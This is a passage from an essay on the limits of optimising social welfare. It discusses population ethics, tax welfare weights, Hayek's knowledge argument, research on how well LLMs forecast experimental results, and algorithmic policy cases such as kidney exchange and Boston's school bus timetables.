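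The view partly assumes its own results. MacAskill acknowledges that he confines barely good experiences to a small region mainly because doing so gives a plausible theory. The view also has odd implications. If the squares stood for whole lives, a government should sometimes help a person with an unusual life instead of a worse-off person with an ordinary one, because the unusual life lights a darker part of the grid. This is one reason MacAskill prefers to count experiences, but he must then accept a version of the repugnant conclusion in which the lives contain a lot of joy and almost as much suffering.

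MacAskill thinks suffering is the view's biggest problem. Suppose 400 people are already suffering in much the same way, at −100 each, in a corner of the grid. Each of the four squares they affect receives about 10,000 units, enough for nearly the maximum effect. Adding 40 more such people lowers the value of the world by only about 0.00004. One barely good life at 0.001, in a world with no others, raises it by about 0.001. So the view implies that creating all 41 people would improve the world. MacAskill could make such cases rarer by setting the limit much higher, but he can't remove them. If he instead let suffering add up without limit, a tiny chance of enough suffering would outweigh everything else. He thinks we must accept one of these results or stop ranking prospects by their average value.

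The Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to the whole project. It argues that variety is valuable because people find out how to live by trying different things, which Mill called "experiments in living". Nobody can map all worthwhile experiences in advance, since that would require knowing what future people will discover. In its view, MacAskill's map reflects only the intuitions of the people who drew it, and a formula built to fit those intuitions will give the answers they want.

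This is a strong objection to using the formula to plan the future, but a weaker one to the theory itself, because any moral theory has to fit some of our judgements, and Mill also relied on his own. The Cosmos Institute accepts that some futures are much better than others, so it needs some way of comparing them too. It could reply that people can see that freedom is better than tyranny without a grid of nine squares, but that wouldn't help anyone choose between a larger free society and a happier one.

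### Adding fairness to the tax system

People have also tried to make the measures used to set taxes reflect more of what they care about. A tax reform makes some people richer and others poorer, and a utilitarian gives each pound more weight if it goes to someone who gets more good from it. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed letting the weights reflect other values too. A libertarian, for example, could give more weight to people who already pay a lot of tax. Officials would use the weights to judge small changes to the existing system, without needing a measure of how good a whole tax system is.

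Sher (2021) proved in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that such weights lead to circular rankings unless the weights depend only on how well off people are. Sher's main example is roughly this, with invented names and amounts. Eve, Ian and Wes can each earn £40,000 a year, but the effort feels to them like losing £20,000. Under policy 1, Eve pays a fixed tax of £20,000 and Wes pays a fixed £10,000. Tax would take everything Ian earned, so he doesn't work and pays nothing. Policy 2 swaps the tax rules for Eve and Ian.

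| | Eve's tax | Ian's tax | Wes's tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | £20,000 | £0 | £10,000 | £30,000 |
| Policy 2 | £0 | £20,000 | £10,000 | £30,000 |

Eve doesn't mind which policy she faces. Under policy 1 she keeps £20,000, which just makes up for the effort, and under policy 2 she neither gets the money nor makes the effort. The same is true of Ian, and nothing changes for Wes. Since nobody gains or loses from a switch, the two policies are equally good whatever the weights are.

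Suppose the government takes another £100 from Eve and gives it to Wes. By libertarian weights, this makes things worse under policy 1, because Eve already pays more tax than Wes, but better under policy 2, because she pays less. Yet all three people are still indifferent between policy 1 with the transfer and policy 2 with the transfer. The ranking is therefore circular, because policy 2 with the transfer is better than policy 2 alone, which is as good as policy 1 alone, which is better than policy 1 with the transfer, which is as good as policy 2 with the transfer. A utilitarian avoids this because Eve is equally well off under both policies, so the transfer is either good in both cases or bad in both.

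The general proof assumes that the amount of money people would need to make up for their effort doesn't depend on how rich they are. Sher expects a similar result without that assumption but hasn't proved it.

Officials may not be able to avoid Sher's cycles by using the weights only once, on today's tax system. If they find that the system could be better, they will want to examine the improved system too, and the cycles can arise even among policies that differ very little.

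Sher doesn't conclude that only well-being matters. A government could instead maximise a measure such as this one:

α × (total well-being) − (1 − α) × (total wrong done by taxing people)

This gives a consistent ranking, but the government may then have to choose a policy that is worse for everyone. Suppose everyone finds two policies equally good, but one of them is fairer. If fairness matters in itself, the fairer policy is better. If everyone's income then rises by a penny under the unfair policy, everyone prefers that policy, but it is still worse if fairness matters more than the pennies. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell take this as a reason to count only well-being, while Sen takes the same result as a reason to stop insisting that whatever everyone prefers is better.

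### Living with the conflicts

The theorems about social good show that no measure of it can have every property people want. Maps have a similar limit. Mathematicians proved long ago that no flat map of the world can show every area and every shape correctly, but people still make maps, because a sailor and a census office can each choose one that keeps what they need. Before Arrow's theorem, someone dissatisfied with majority voting could keep looking for a rule with no faults. Saez and Stantcheva could also reasonably hope to add fairness to the tax system without ever making everyone worse off. We now know that these hopes conflict with other things people want, because someone wrote the demands down precisely enough to prove it.

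A government's measure of social good applies to everyone, including people who would have given up a different condition. Total utilitarianism and several of its rivals are consistent and have serious defenders. The theorems narrow the choice to a list of measures, each with a known drawback, but people who accept every proof can still disagree about which drawback is worst.

These problems apply to a minister's judgement as well as to a formula, so they are no reason to prefer the minister's judgement. If she ranks every population consistently, her ranking breaks one of Arrhenius's four conditions. If she wants fairness to count for its own sake, she must sometimes choose an option that everyone likes less. She can avoid these problems only by contradicting herself or by leaving some options unranked, and a formula can also leave options unranked.

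## Can anyone predict what a policy will do?

A government that has chosen an imperfect measure of social good still has to forecast how well people would fare under policies no one has tried. The economist Friedrich Hayek thought central planners could never do this for a whole economy, however good their mathematics.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that economists had already solved the mathematical problem of how best to use resources when planners know everyone's preferences, every resource and every way of making things. One condition of the solution is that the rate at which one good can replace another must be the same in every use. Suppose a bakery could replace a tonne of coal with two tonnes of wood, while a pottery would need four. If the bakery gives the pottery a tonne of coal for three tonnes of wood,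 each has a tonne of wood to spare, so the original division wasted fuel.

Hayek objected that nobody has all this information. Much of it concerns particular places and moments. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by filling steamers that would otherwise sail half-empty. What the shipper knows today may be useless next week, and he might struggle to put some of it into words. A planner's statistics would leave out such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location.

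Hayek thought that prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less tin even though hardly any of them have heard of the mine.

Hayek was taking part in a long dispute about socialism. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a country without private ownership of factories and machines would have no real market prices for them, so its planners couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set the prices itself. Lange proposed doing this by trial and error, raising the prices of goods that ran short and cutting the prices of goods that piled up. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) say in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that Hayek was replying mainly to Lange and Lerner.

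Hayek's argument is strongest against a government that decides things in detail. Officials who want to tell every factory how much tin to use need to know what its managers know, but officials choosing between two rates of income tax only need to know how people will respond overall, because businesses will go on using their own knowledge under either rate. So a government that took Hayek seriously could still rank policies with a welfare function, provided the policies were general rules that left the details to other people.

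In his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek questioned these broader forecasts too. He complained that economists explained unemployment by total spending because they had statistics on it. He thought the real cause was usually a mismatch between the jobs on offer and the workers available, which nobody could measure well. In his view, governments that acted on the spending theory had caused inflation and made unemployment worse. He compared an economy to a ball game. Someone who knows the rules can tell what sort of thing will happen, but to predict the score he would need to know the state of every player's muscles and attention from moment to moment. Hayek thought economists could likewise predict general patterns but not particular results. Researchers have since collected a good deal of evidence that bears on how far he was right.

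### Whether AI can collect the knowledge

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It can record knowledge people used to carry in their heads, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers, and it can process far more information in one place than any human manager could. A shopkeeper might once have known better than a distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can now work this out at headquarters from sales data.

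They set out the argument in a model of a firm with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. Suppose that running the cafés together multiplies the value of this effort by λ, and that a manager without a headquarters would get only a fraction α of the value. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that it is more efficient for headquarters to own both cafés whenever:

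λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise the value of the effort by more than 60%. But if only the manager can hold the local knowledge, it is better for her to own the café, because she has more reason to learn about the neighbourhood if she can profit from it. In this model, AI turns her knowledge into something that headquarters can own. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find the early evidence largely consistent with this.

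Another economist, Avi Goldfarb, argues in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that the opposite could happen. He points out that people at headquarters have unspoken knowledge too. A café chain's central staff know about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already covers many local decisions. With a good enough AI system, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a large company does, and would no longer need a head office. Goldfarb adds that the technology has spread quickly so far, so there is no obvious reason why only large organisations would have it. He also has doubts about drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of a firm.

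Those doubts seem justified. Walmart's data are useful because they record what people buy with their own money, at prices that Walmart's competitors help to set. A planner who abolished the competitors would lose much of that information. Shoppers also don't choose what to buy in order to mislead Walmart, but a factory manager whose targets depend on what he reports to the ministry has a good reason to understate what his factory can make. Better computers may help the ministry detect false reports, but they won't remove his reason for making them.

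A government that wants to maximise well-being also needs knowledge that prices don't convey. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) applies Hayek's argument to ethics inside software companies. A programmer may know that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, and think of this as a technical compromise. A manager may know which users would be harmed if the data leaked, but not know that the system keeps it. The price of tin rises when it is scarce, but nothing comparable happens when users lose their privacy, so Gogoll thinks that nothing automatically brings the two pieces of knowledge together. Markets have this problem as well as planners, even if markets are better at getting people to save tin.

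### A theorem about planning, and a simulation

Two recent papers try to settle the old dispute with mathematics and computers. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues, 2026) translates part of Mises's theory into formal logic. Its language covers actors, actions, ends, things and times, and can express statements such as "at time t, actor a ranks end E above end F". According to one theorem, a person who loses one unit of a good gives up the least urgent use they had for it. If Robinson Crusoe has three buckets of water, for drinking, cooking and washing, and loses one, he gives up the washing. Mises treated this as part of what it means to act, but the proof needs five extra premises, including that the buckets are interchangeable. Lean, a proof-checking program, verified the main proofs. It also verified that every axiom holds in a model of Crusoe's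 island, which shows that the axioms don't contradict one another.

Komendarczyk and colleagues also plan to show in later work that a general planning problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm could take any economy and any target and always answer correctly whether the economy can reach the target. Their sketch of the proof matches every computer program with an economy, so an algorithm that could answer this question for every economy could also determine which programs eventually stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

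Lean has not checked this part, and even a finished proof would rule out less than it seems to. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and planners could likewise solve the problem for a particular economy. If a government has a finite list of options, a computer can in principle try them all, though a long enough list would take too long in practice. A trading system that follows fixed rules can't solve an undecidable problem either, because a computer could imitate it. The theorem is about what a planner could compute from a complete description of the economy, which Hayek argued no planner has.

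The theorems that Lean did check are little help with forecasting. They imply that Crusoe will give up his least urgent use of water, but not which use that is. Komendarczyk and colleagues also hold that statistics can illustrate such laws but never refute them. If a study fails to find job losses among workers whose output is worth less than the minimum wage, they conclude that the study is flawed. A minister who agreed still couldn't deduce from the axioms how many jobs a particular minimum wage would eliminate.

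In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) made a planner compete with firms in simulated economies of 150 industries. The planner calculates how much each industry must produce, given that industries use one another's products. For example, suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, making a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel, and the public wants 90 tonnes of steel. The country then has to produce 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal, because the coal industry uses 10 tonnes of the steel. The simulated firms instead respond to prices, which rise when goods run short.

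Fernández Salguero scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality and pollution. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for the firms and 0.27 for a version of the market with more arbitrage and hedging. In a simulated fuel crisis, about 8% of essential demand went unmet under the planner, compared with 78% under the ordinary market.

But Fernández Salguero explains why these figures are not evidence that planning works better in reality. The planner knew which industries depended on which, and the firms did not use that information. In a typical simulated economy, 41% of industries had no firms at all, so nobody could respond to a shortage there. The program also set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Neither the planner nor the firms could invent new products, though many economists consider such invention the main benefit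 of markets. The planner's information about demand contained some error, but otherwise it started with most of the information that Hayek thought no planner could get.

### People respond to the policy

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas described another obstacle to forecasting. Economists used to estimate from past data how people behave, then assume they would behave the same way under a new policy. Lucas pointed out that people adapt to policies, so a pattern in the data can disappear as soon as a government relies on it.

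His best-known example was the link between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true relationship is:

unemployment = 5 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

In the past, people expected inflation of 2%. In years when it unexpectedly reached 4%, unemployment fell from 5% to 4%, because firms mistook a general rise in prices for extra demand for their own products and hired more workers. An economist looking at these data may advise the government to keep inflation at 4% to keep unemployment at 4%. This works at first, but once people expect 4%, inflation no longer exceeds their expectations, and unemployment returns to 5% while inflation stays at 4%.

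More data of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since it would all have come from years when people expected 2%. Lucas thought economists should instead model what people want and what they know, and work out how they would behave under the new policy. Many economists took his advice, but their models depend on assumptions about what people want, and those assumptions can also be wrong or go out of date.

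The critique matters most when people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do, as with inflation, taxes and bank rescues. It matters less for a vaccine, which works in the body whatever anyone expects, though some parents may stop vaccinating their children once the disease becomes rare. Goodhart's law describes a similar problem, in which a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

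One way round the critique is to try the new policy on some people and see how they respond. But as Elster argued about worker-run firms, a small trial can miss what would happen if everyone were affected. Suppose a training scheme helps 1,000 people find jobs, but they take some of those jobs from people outside the trial. The trial will show a larger benefit than a national scheme would deliver.

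### Predicting one life

Sociologists and computer scientists have tested how well anyone can predict what will happen to a particular family. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth through home visits and interviews with parents, teachers and the children themselves. They invited other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including each child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted, before outsiders had seen the results.

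The competitors got 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, from the child's birth up to the age of nine. They also got the six outcomes for half the families, so that they could train their models, and had to predict the outcomes for the rest. In the end 160 teams made valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored them by:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

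A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 is only a small improvement on guessing the average. If that guess were typically wrong by 0.60 of a grade point, the best model would still be wrong by about 0.54.

A simple model did almost as well as the winners, and better than many entries, using four facts about each family: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they were badly wrong about the same families. This suggests that the data lacked the information needed to predict those families' outcomes, and that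 a better method would not have helped.

Salganik and colleagues note that researchers had written more than 750 articles using these data. Those researchers may have understood less about children's lives than they thought. Or they may have understood a lot, but should also have understood why a life is hard to predict. A parent's sudden illness when a child is 12 can greatly change the child's life, and a survey taken at age nine can't include it.

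The competition took place in 2017, and AI systems have since become much better at imitating particular people. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, one team interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had language models answer a social survey as each of them would. The models matched people's answers 85% as well as the people matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later. So if someone gives the same answer 80% of the time, her model matches her about 68% of the time. This is impressive, but predicting what someone will say about her beliefs next week is easier than predicting whether she will lose her home in six years.

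### Predicting the average effect in a trial

Governments more often need to know how a policy will affect a large group on average, which is easier to predict because much of the luck in individual lives cancels out. If people's earnings typically differ from the average by £10,000, the average for a random sample of 2,500 people will typically be within a few hundred pounds of the average for everyone.

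Researchers have asked language models to predict the results of experiments. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reported that GPT-4's forecasts for a large psychology experiment had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) reported a correlation of 0.85 across 70 American survey experiments.

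*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the published version, confirms that the forecasts were about as accurate as pooled human ones, including for studies still unreleased when the model's training data ended. But the forecast effects were systematically too large, which correlation doesn't reveal. If three policies have effects of 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the truth. A government could use such forecasts to find the best policy, but it might be badly misled about whether any of the policies is worth its cost.

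Surveys are also an easier test than real life. When the same researchers tried 15 very large studies that each compared many treatments, the correlations were lower, though still similar to those of experts. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) had a language model predict the results of 276 field experiments, which test people in their ordinary surroundings. It was right about 78% of the time, according to *The AI interviewer*. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that it did worse on subjects such as gender, ethnicity and social norms. Governments and their critics often disagree about what policies on these subjects will do.

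Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained a small model on the answers of about 400,000 people in 210 past experiments. On studies it had never seen, its predicted answers matched the real ones 26% better than before this training. But *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns against relying on this kind of match. A model could correctly predict how many people support a tax and still be wrong about how many would change their minds if they learned what it pays for.

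*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated small groups discussing foreign policy, some as equals and some advising a leader. In five out of six comparisons, the treatments shifted the simulated groups' decisions in the same direction as those of real groups. Zhu and colleagues think such simulations can help researchers choose which treatments to test on people, even when the simulations get the size of an effect wrong.

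The best evidence on actual policies is from November 2026. The economist Eva Vivalt collected plans that researchers had registered before running economic experiments, and gave them to six language models without access to the internet. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, then compared the models' forecasts with the results, using only papers released after each model's training data ended. For the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, there were 862 forecasts from 21 papers. Effects and errors are in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people normally differ:

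| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| The average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.035 |

If people's earnings have a standard deviation of £10,000, the median error is £530 and the average error is £980. Astra's squared errors were about 39% lower than those from guessing the average effect, and part of the remaining error came from noise in the experiments. On a smaller set of questions where Vivalt could subtract that noise, the squared errors were about 55% lower. In the families study, the reduction for school grades was about 20%, but the two tests are too different to compare closely.

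The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each model gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, they did so between 75% and 83% of the time, and for the oldest, GPT-5.1, 65%. Ranges matter because a small average error can still be large enough to change a decision. Suppose a training scheme costs £1,200 per person and a model predicts that it will raise earnings by £1,500. If the true gain is £980 lower, the scheme costs more than it adds to earnings. The same error would not change the decision if the predicted gain were £5,000.

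There are three reasons to expect worse forecasts outside Vivalt's sample. The researchers had described their experiments in detail, and longer descriptions tended to go with better forecasts, but a minister with a new idea may have only a paragraph. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions and used 1,459, because many had no clear match in the published results. And nearly all the studies were randomised trials, which researchers usually run on a limited number of people for a limited time. Vivalt took care to exclude results that a model might have seen, and the forecasts still beat the simple average when she left out up to half the papers, starting with those that the models had predicted best.

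The models predicted the size of particular effects, not just a general pattern, which is much more than Hayek's remarks about ball games would lead one to expect. But he might reply that a trial is an unusually orderly game, because the researcher chooses the players, the rules and when it ends.

### Predicting the course of a society

Forecasts for a whole society have a worse record. The Forecasting Collaborative asked social scientists to predict how American society would change over a year in areas including political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. It gave them past data on each. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports that 86 teams made 359 forecasts in the first round. On average, they were no more accurate than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple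 rules such as predicting that nothing will change. Teams did better if they knew the subject, used simple models and relied on past data.

Experts in a society's problems may therefore be poor guides to where it is heading. But the test covered forecasts of what would happen, not of what a policy would do, and someone may be able to predict the second without being able to predict the first. For example, a doctor may have no idea how long a patient will live and still know that he would live longer if he stopped smoking.

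Forecasting has also improved since then. Vivalt cites a July 2026 report by the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models have probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. But nobody can yet know how well these systems predict the distant future, because a 30-year forecast made in 2026 can't be checked until 2056.

People's values also change over such periods. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* describes a test of a theory about which side's arguments on each issue have more appeal. For 60 survey questions, the theory's forecasts for 2021 had an average squared error of 29.7, compared with 32.7 for a simple benchmark and 29.7 for extending existing trends. A government planning for what people will want in 30 years can't assume they will want the same things as now, and it has little besides existing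 trends on which to base a forecast.

It is also hard to learn from history which policies work in the long run. Suppose a policy raises economic growth from 1.5% to 1.6% a year. After 30 years the country is about 3% richer than it would have been, which is a large gain. But if growth could be anywhere between 1% and 2% for other reasons, income after 30 years could vary by about a third, so nobody could detect the policy's 3% from one country's national income.

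### What a government needs to predict

A government that optimises usually needs to predict how many people will end up at each level of well-being, but not which people. Suppose that Ann would have a well-being of 16 and Ben 4 without a policy, and the reverse with it. Utilitarians, prioritarians and people who use leximin would all rank the two outcomes equally, because their rules ignore who has which number. So the families study's poor results in predicting individual lives are no objection to using a welfare function to set a tax rate.

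Individual predictions matter when officials decide whom to help or whom to investigate. Salganik and colleagues warn governments that use predictive models in criminal justice and child protection to check whether the predictions are accurate enough, and whether a complex model is any better than a simple one. A weak prediction may be good enough for deciding which families to offer a free nursery place, since a mistake does little harm, but not for deciding which children to take away from their parents.

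Knowing a policy's average effect is enough to apply some welfare functions but not others. A scheme that gives everyone £100 has the same average effect as one that gives half the people £300 each and costs the other half £100 each. Someone who cares more about the badly off needs to know which scheme it is and who is likely to lose. Trials can provide some of this information, because researchers can compare how many people are poor with the scheme and without it. But effects on particular groups are harder to estimate than the average, since each group contains fewer people.

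Policies whose main effects come late, such as building a railway or cutting carbon emissions, require long-run forecasts. Even then, as with the prices in a futarchy, an error that raises the estimated value of every option equally does not affect the choice between them. But an official who overestimates the population in 2056 may choose wrongly between a railway and a flood barrier if the value of only one of them depends on population.

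Finding the best of many policies is harder than comparing two. A government that can adopt or reject each of thirty policies has more than a billion combinations to choose from, and the effect of one policy may depend on the others. For example, a tax credit might encourage people to work only if they can also find childcare. *The AI interviewer* mentions a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments, but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Newer models may do better, but researchers have run far fewer trials of combinations than of single policies, so there is less evidence to learn from.

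A search for the best policy also tends to pick one whose forecast is too high. Suppose that 100 policies would all score 50, and that the forecasts have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest forecast will be about 75 on average. A government that chooses that policy will still get 50, although no single forecast was biased. Forecasters can correct for this by scaling down their more extreme predictions, if they know how large their errors usually are. In Vivalt's study, when two of Astra's forecasts differed by 0.10, the results differed by about 0.086 on average, so only a small correction would be needed. But researchers had thought those policies worth testing. A computer that searched a billion combinations would soon reach policies unlike any that have been tried, and nobody knows how large the forecast errors would be for those.

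McCarthy's student avoided most of this by comparing one new visa policy with the old one. To improve matters, she only had to be right about which policy would work better. A country could check her forecast by admitting visitors without visas from a few places before extending the policy to others.

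## What happened when public decisions were given to a formula

The objection's third premise is that an unsettled formula does worse than whatever a government would otherwise use. Past results bear on this claim, because officials have already let formulas help decide who gets a kidney, when schools open and which drugs a health service buys. These tasks are all much smaller than running a society, and the alternative to the formula was different in each case.

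### Kidney exchange

Around 40% of people who offer a kidney to a relative or friend turn out to be medically incompatible with them, according to Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025), in *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*. Kidney exchange, which Conitzer used as an example of a moral decision that needs a computer, makes use of these offers. Suppose Ann, Ben and Eve each need a kidney and each has a willing donor who doesn't match:

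| Donor | Patients who could take the kidney |
|---|---|
| Ann's husband | Ben |
| Ben's sister | Ann, Eve |
| Eve's son | Ann |

A doctor might notice that Ann's husband can give a kidney to Ben while Ben's sister gives one to Ann, which leaves Eve without a transplant. But if Ben's sister gives to Eve instead, and Eve's son gives to Ann, all three patients get a kidney.

Surgeons usually do all the operations in a cycle at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own relative has received a kidney. A three-way cycle takes six operations at once, so most programmes limit the length of cycles. A computer can always find the best combination quickly if only two-way swaps are allowed, but allowing three-way cycles makes the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Programmes still manage in practice.

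Most programmes maximise the number of transplants, at least as a first step. Spain's breaks ties by choosing the plan with the most separate exchanges, which keeps cycles short, then the one with the most backup options in case someone falls ill, and finally the one with the best individual matches. Doctors and economists chose these aims, and the choice wasn't purely technical. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) reports that when an early American programme allowed only two-way swaps, serving the highest-priority patients first also gave the most transplants. Once three-way cycles were allowed, the two aims could conflict, and the designers chose to maximise transplants. For example, if a fourth patient, Dan, had top priority and could swap only with Ben, serving him would mean two transplants instead of three.

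NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025) records that Britain's sharing scheme produced 810 transplants between April 2021 and March 2025, and that 51% of registered patients received one. Only 71% of the transplants the computer identified went ahead, because doctors do further tests and patients fall ill. The scheme does little for the patients who are hardest to match. Of the 96 patients whose antibodies react to practically every donor, three (3%) got a kidney, compared with 57% of those who react to almost none.

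The American figures are larger but harder to interpret. The National Kidney Registry has arranged more than 10,000 transplants since 2008, including 1,744 in 2024, though its total also includes other arrangements, such as vouchers for people who donate now so that a relative can receive a kidney later. The whole country had 5,968 transplants from living donors in 2008, according to the National Kidney Registry (2024), and 6,419 in 2024, according to Axios' *Kidney donations dip amid transplant scrutiny* (2026). The registry went from 22 transplants a year to 1,744 while the national total rose by about 450. Perhaps the total would have fallen without the registry, or perhaps many of its donors would have given a kidney in some other way, so the number of transplants it arranged can't be taken as the number it added.

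Without paired exchange, some patients would have taken a kidney from their own badly matched donor. In Britain, 79% of kidneys transplanted despite a tissue mismatch were still working after five years, compared with 91% of those from paired exchange. The two groups of patients may differ in other ways, but this is some evidence that exchange improves the results of transplants as well as increasing their number.

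Kidney exchange is one of the few policies that leave hardly anyone worse off than if they didn't exist, because everyone takes part voluntarily and nobody's donor gives a kidney unless that patient gets one. The formula determines whether Eve or Dan goes without a kidney, but doesn't require taking one from either of them.

### Boston's buses

In 2016 Boston spent $120 million taking nearly 30,000 students to school on 650 buses. Planning the routes by hand took weeks. The next year the school district held a competition to find a better method, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won. Its program assigned students to stops, joined the stops into routes and assigned buses to the routes, using as few buses as it could. Officials checked and adjusted the routes before using them. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that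 the district's fleet shrank by 7% that summer. The new routes saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year.

The same team then worked on start times. If schools open at different times, one bus can serve several of them, so the timetable largely determines how many buses a city needs. Boston had last reorganised its start times in 1990. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) describes what happened next. The district consulted about 10,000 people and settled on its goals:

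- Let more teenagers start after 8 a.m., because early starts harm their health.
- Send fewer young children home after 4 p.m.
- Look after students with special needs.
- Spend less on buses.
- Share out the popular start times fairly between racial groups.

The program took about half an hour to search a set of possible timetables whose number has 120 zeros. The result met the district's own goals much better than the existing timetable did. The most popular start time was between 8 and 9 a.m. Under the existing timetable, 39% of white students started then, a higher share than in any other group. Under the new plan, about 54% of each major racial group would have. The plan could also have saved the city up to $15 million a year.

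But the plan changed the start times of 84% of schools, some from 9:30 to 7:15. A parent complained in the Dorchester Reporter's *The algorithm method is a problem when it comes to parents* that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would rise from 6 to 29. More than 8,000 people signed a petition. On 22 December 2017, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the new times for the coming year. In a letter printed in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he said they would have disrupted families more than the district had intended.

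The program was not designed to avoid that disruption. The Regulatory Review found that officials had considered "minimizing overall change in the system" as a goal but had given priority to others. A program with no term for disruption would choose a timetable that moved 50 more schools than another if it saved one more dollar.

Ito, in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, blamed the political process that set the goals, not the algorithm. He also thought most people would have preferred the new timetable if they had understood what it was for. This seems too hopeful. Most of the protesters came from richer areas and may have been defending their good start times, but the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, because poorer families would find it harder to rearrange their days. A mother who has to be at work by seven can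 understand the reasons for a timetable and still be unable to fit her day around it.

A better explanation is that the district consulted people about goals in the abstract, and hardly anyone could tell how "equity" would change their own mornings until the timetable came out. Hanson's futarchy has the same weakness, since voters may not realise that they care about remote villages until someone proposes to close them.

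### A second attempt in San Francisco

Two of the Boston designers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, tried again in San Francisco with the researcher Zhen Lian. This time they built a program fast enough for officials to compare the cost and disruption of thousands of good timetables, instead of giving them a single best one. The district changed the times of all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*. INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that most of the elementary school families and staff who answered a survey approved of the change.

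The designers were assessing their own work, and the pandemic had already disrupted everyone's routines by 2021. Even so, this is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this field. Much the same people applied much the same mathematics to the same kind of problem, and the main difference was when the people in charge saw the trade-offs.

A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Let's Have a Conversation*, Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) had language models play parents, principals and officials, each with hidden preferences about a timetable for ten schools. Another model had to find the timetable that each character liked best. It succeeded 17% of the time after a single exchange, in which the characters tried to explain everything at the start, and 65% after a conversation. However, the characters' preferences were fixed, and real parents may change their minds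 during the process.

### Louisville and Goodhart's law

The Boston project also led to a company, AlphaRoute. In 2023 the school district that covers Louisville, Kentucky, was short of drivers and used AlphaRoute's software to cut its bus routes from 730 to 600. On the first day of term, buses failed to collect some children and brought others home at nearly 10 p.m. The district cancelled more than a week of classes (Loller, O'Brien and Schreiner, 2023, *The tech company touting its MIT connection that stranded Kentucky school kids*).

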